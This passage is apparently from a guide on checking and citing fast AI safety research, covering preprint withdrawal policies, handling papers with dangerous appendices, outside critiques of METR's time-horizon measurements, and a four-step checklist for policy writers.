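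| Withdrawal | A new version gives the reason, but earlier versions keep their full text | Authors can withdraw a submission, and the venue decides whether it stays visible | The author can take the post down, but a notice at the top is more useful |
| Retraction | The journal or conference decides, and authors can add its notice | The venue's organisers decide | No equivalent |

Forum authors can change a post without telling anyone, so dated additions are important. On the LessWrong page for *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a line marked as added on 15 March gives the probable reason OpenAI and Epoch reported different scores for a model and refers readers to the comment that explained it.

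bioRxiv, biology's main preprint server, has rules similar to arXiv's. In *Preprint withdrawals* (2023), it tells authors to post a revised version if they only need to correct information, and to withdraw the paper if they no longer stand by its conclusions. SSRN, a preprint server owned by the publisher Elsevier, goes further in its *SSRN Retraction and Removal Policy*, under which it may remove a preprint's text and abstract after a journal retracts the matching article. As a result, the same paper can be removed from one server and stay readable on another.

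A withdrawal isn't proof of misconduct, so readers should check the stated reason before drawing conclusions about the authors. Rao, Young and colleagues (2024) collected more than 14,000 withdrawn arXiv papers in a dataset called *WithdrarXiv* and sorted the reasons for withdrawal into ten categories.

### When the paper contains dangerous information

Keeping the old version of a paper online is useful when the correction fixes a wrong number, because readers can see what changed. It is harmful when the correction removes a dangerous appendix, because people can still read the appendix in the old version. On arXiv, authors can delete a submission completely only before it is announced. If they withdraw the paper after that, the version with the appendix stays publicly available, and a withdrawal notice that explains the reason may draw attention to it.

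A team that discovers such a mistake should write privately to the server's administrators before posting a new version. bioRxiv removes papers only in extraordinary circumstances, and working instructions for causing harm ought to qualify. The team should also take down its own copies, including code and slides, and ask the event's organisers to do the same. Any public notice should be vague about what the team removed, like the log of withheld material described earlier.

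None of this recovers the copies that people and automated programs have already made. If the appendix was public for six hours, the team should assume that somebody has a copy and warn the affected developer the same day.

### Criticism from outsiders

The quickest way to report an error is to email the authors. A critic who finds a bug in a script might give them a week or two to confirm it, but should go public sooner if a government or company is about to act on the result. Public code and data make criticism much more useful. METR publishes both. Gus Hamilton fitted a curve to METR's data, and METR later tried that curve for its March explanation. It predicted unseen results about as well as METR's own curve.

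Other critics of METR have used forums. The LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks lie between one and four hours, the range that leading models had reached in 2025. Under another post, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who does some work with METR agreed with part of the critic's method for estimating 80% horizons. In biosecurity, 1a3orn's forum post also got results. But a policymaker who finds the original paper may never see the forum criticism.

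A conference track for rebuttals would make them easier to find. Schaeffer and colleagues, cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues, proposed a "Refutations & Critiques" track in a position paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Accepting the paper doesn't mean that NeurIPS has adopted the track, so a critic should check the current call for papers. Such a track would give critics a publication for their CVs, and reviewers would check the rebuttals, which can also be wrong. It would probably be as slow as the conference's other tracks.

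The ML Reproducibility Challenge publishes attempts to repeat results from papers across machine learning. It has drawn those papers from leading conferences and journals, so a sprint report wouldn't normally qualify. The criticisms of METR and of the biosecurity papers described above all appeared on LessWrong, so anyone checking a safety paper should search there as well as in academic databases.

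### Before citing a fast paper in a policy document

Someone about to cite a fast paper can usually make four checks in under an hour:

1. Find the latest version. Start from the paper's own page, not a PDF that a colleague forwarded, and read the version history and any update log. If the paper uses a benchmark, check whether its designers have corrected it since.
2. Read the disclosure. Look for who paid, who supplied the models and whether anyone could block publication. If there is no disclosure, ask the authors, and mention its absence if they don't reply.
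3. Look for a replication or rebuttal. Search the title together with "replication", "error" and "withdrawn", then read the comments under any forum version. Finding nothing is weak evidence that the result is right, since outsiders rarely repeat safety experiments.
4. State the paper's status in the citation, including the version, the date, the models tested and who has checked it.

The last step matters because Vishwarupe and colleagues find that major policy instruments use peer-reviewed research as an input, so officials may assume that any paper in a briefing has passed review.

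Suppose an official wants to write, "AI can now work alone for 12 hours (METR, 2026)." This misreads the measurement. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explained that a time horizon is not how long an AI system can work independently. A better version would be:

> METR estimated in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours (Time Horizon 1.1, after the correction of 3 March). The true task length could plausibly be half or double that.

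An official using that sentence in October 2026 should add that companies have since released stronger models. METR also now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a document takes months to approve, somebody should repeat the first check just before it goes out. A briefing drafted in February with METR's January figures would have been out of date by the first week of March.
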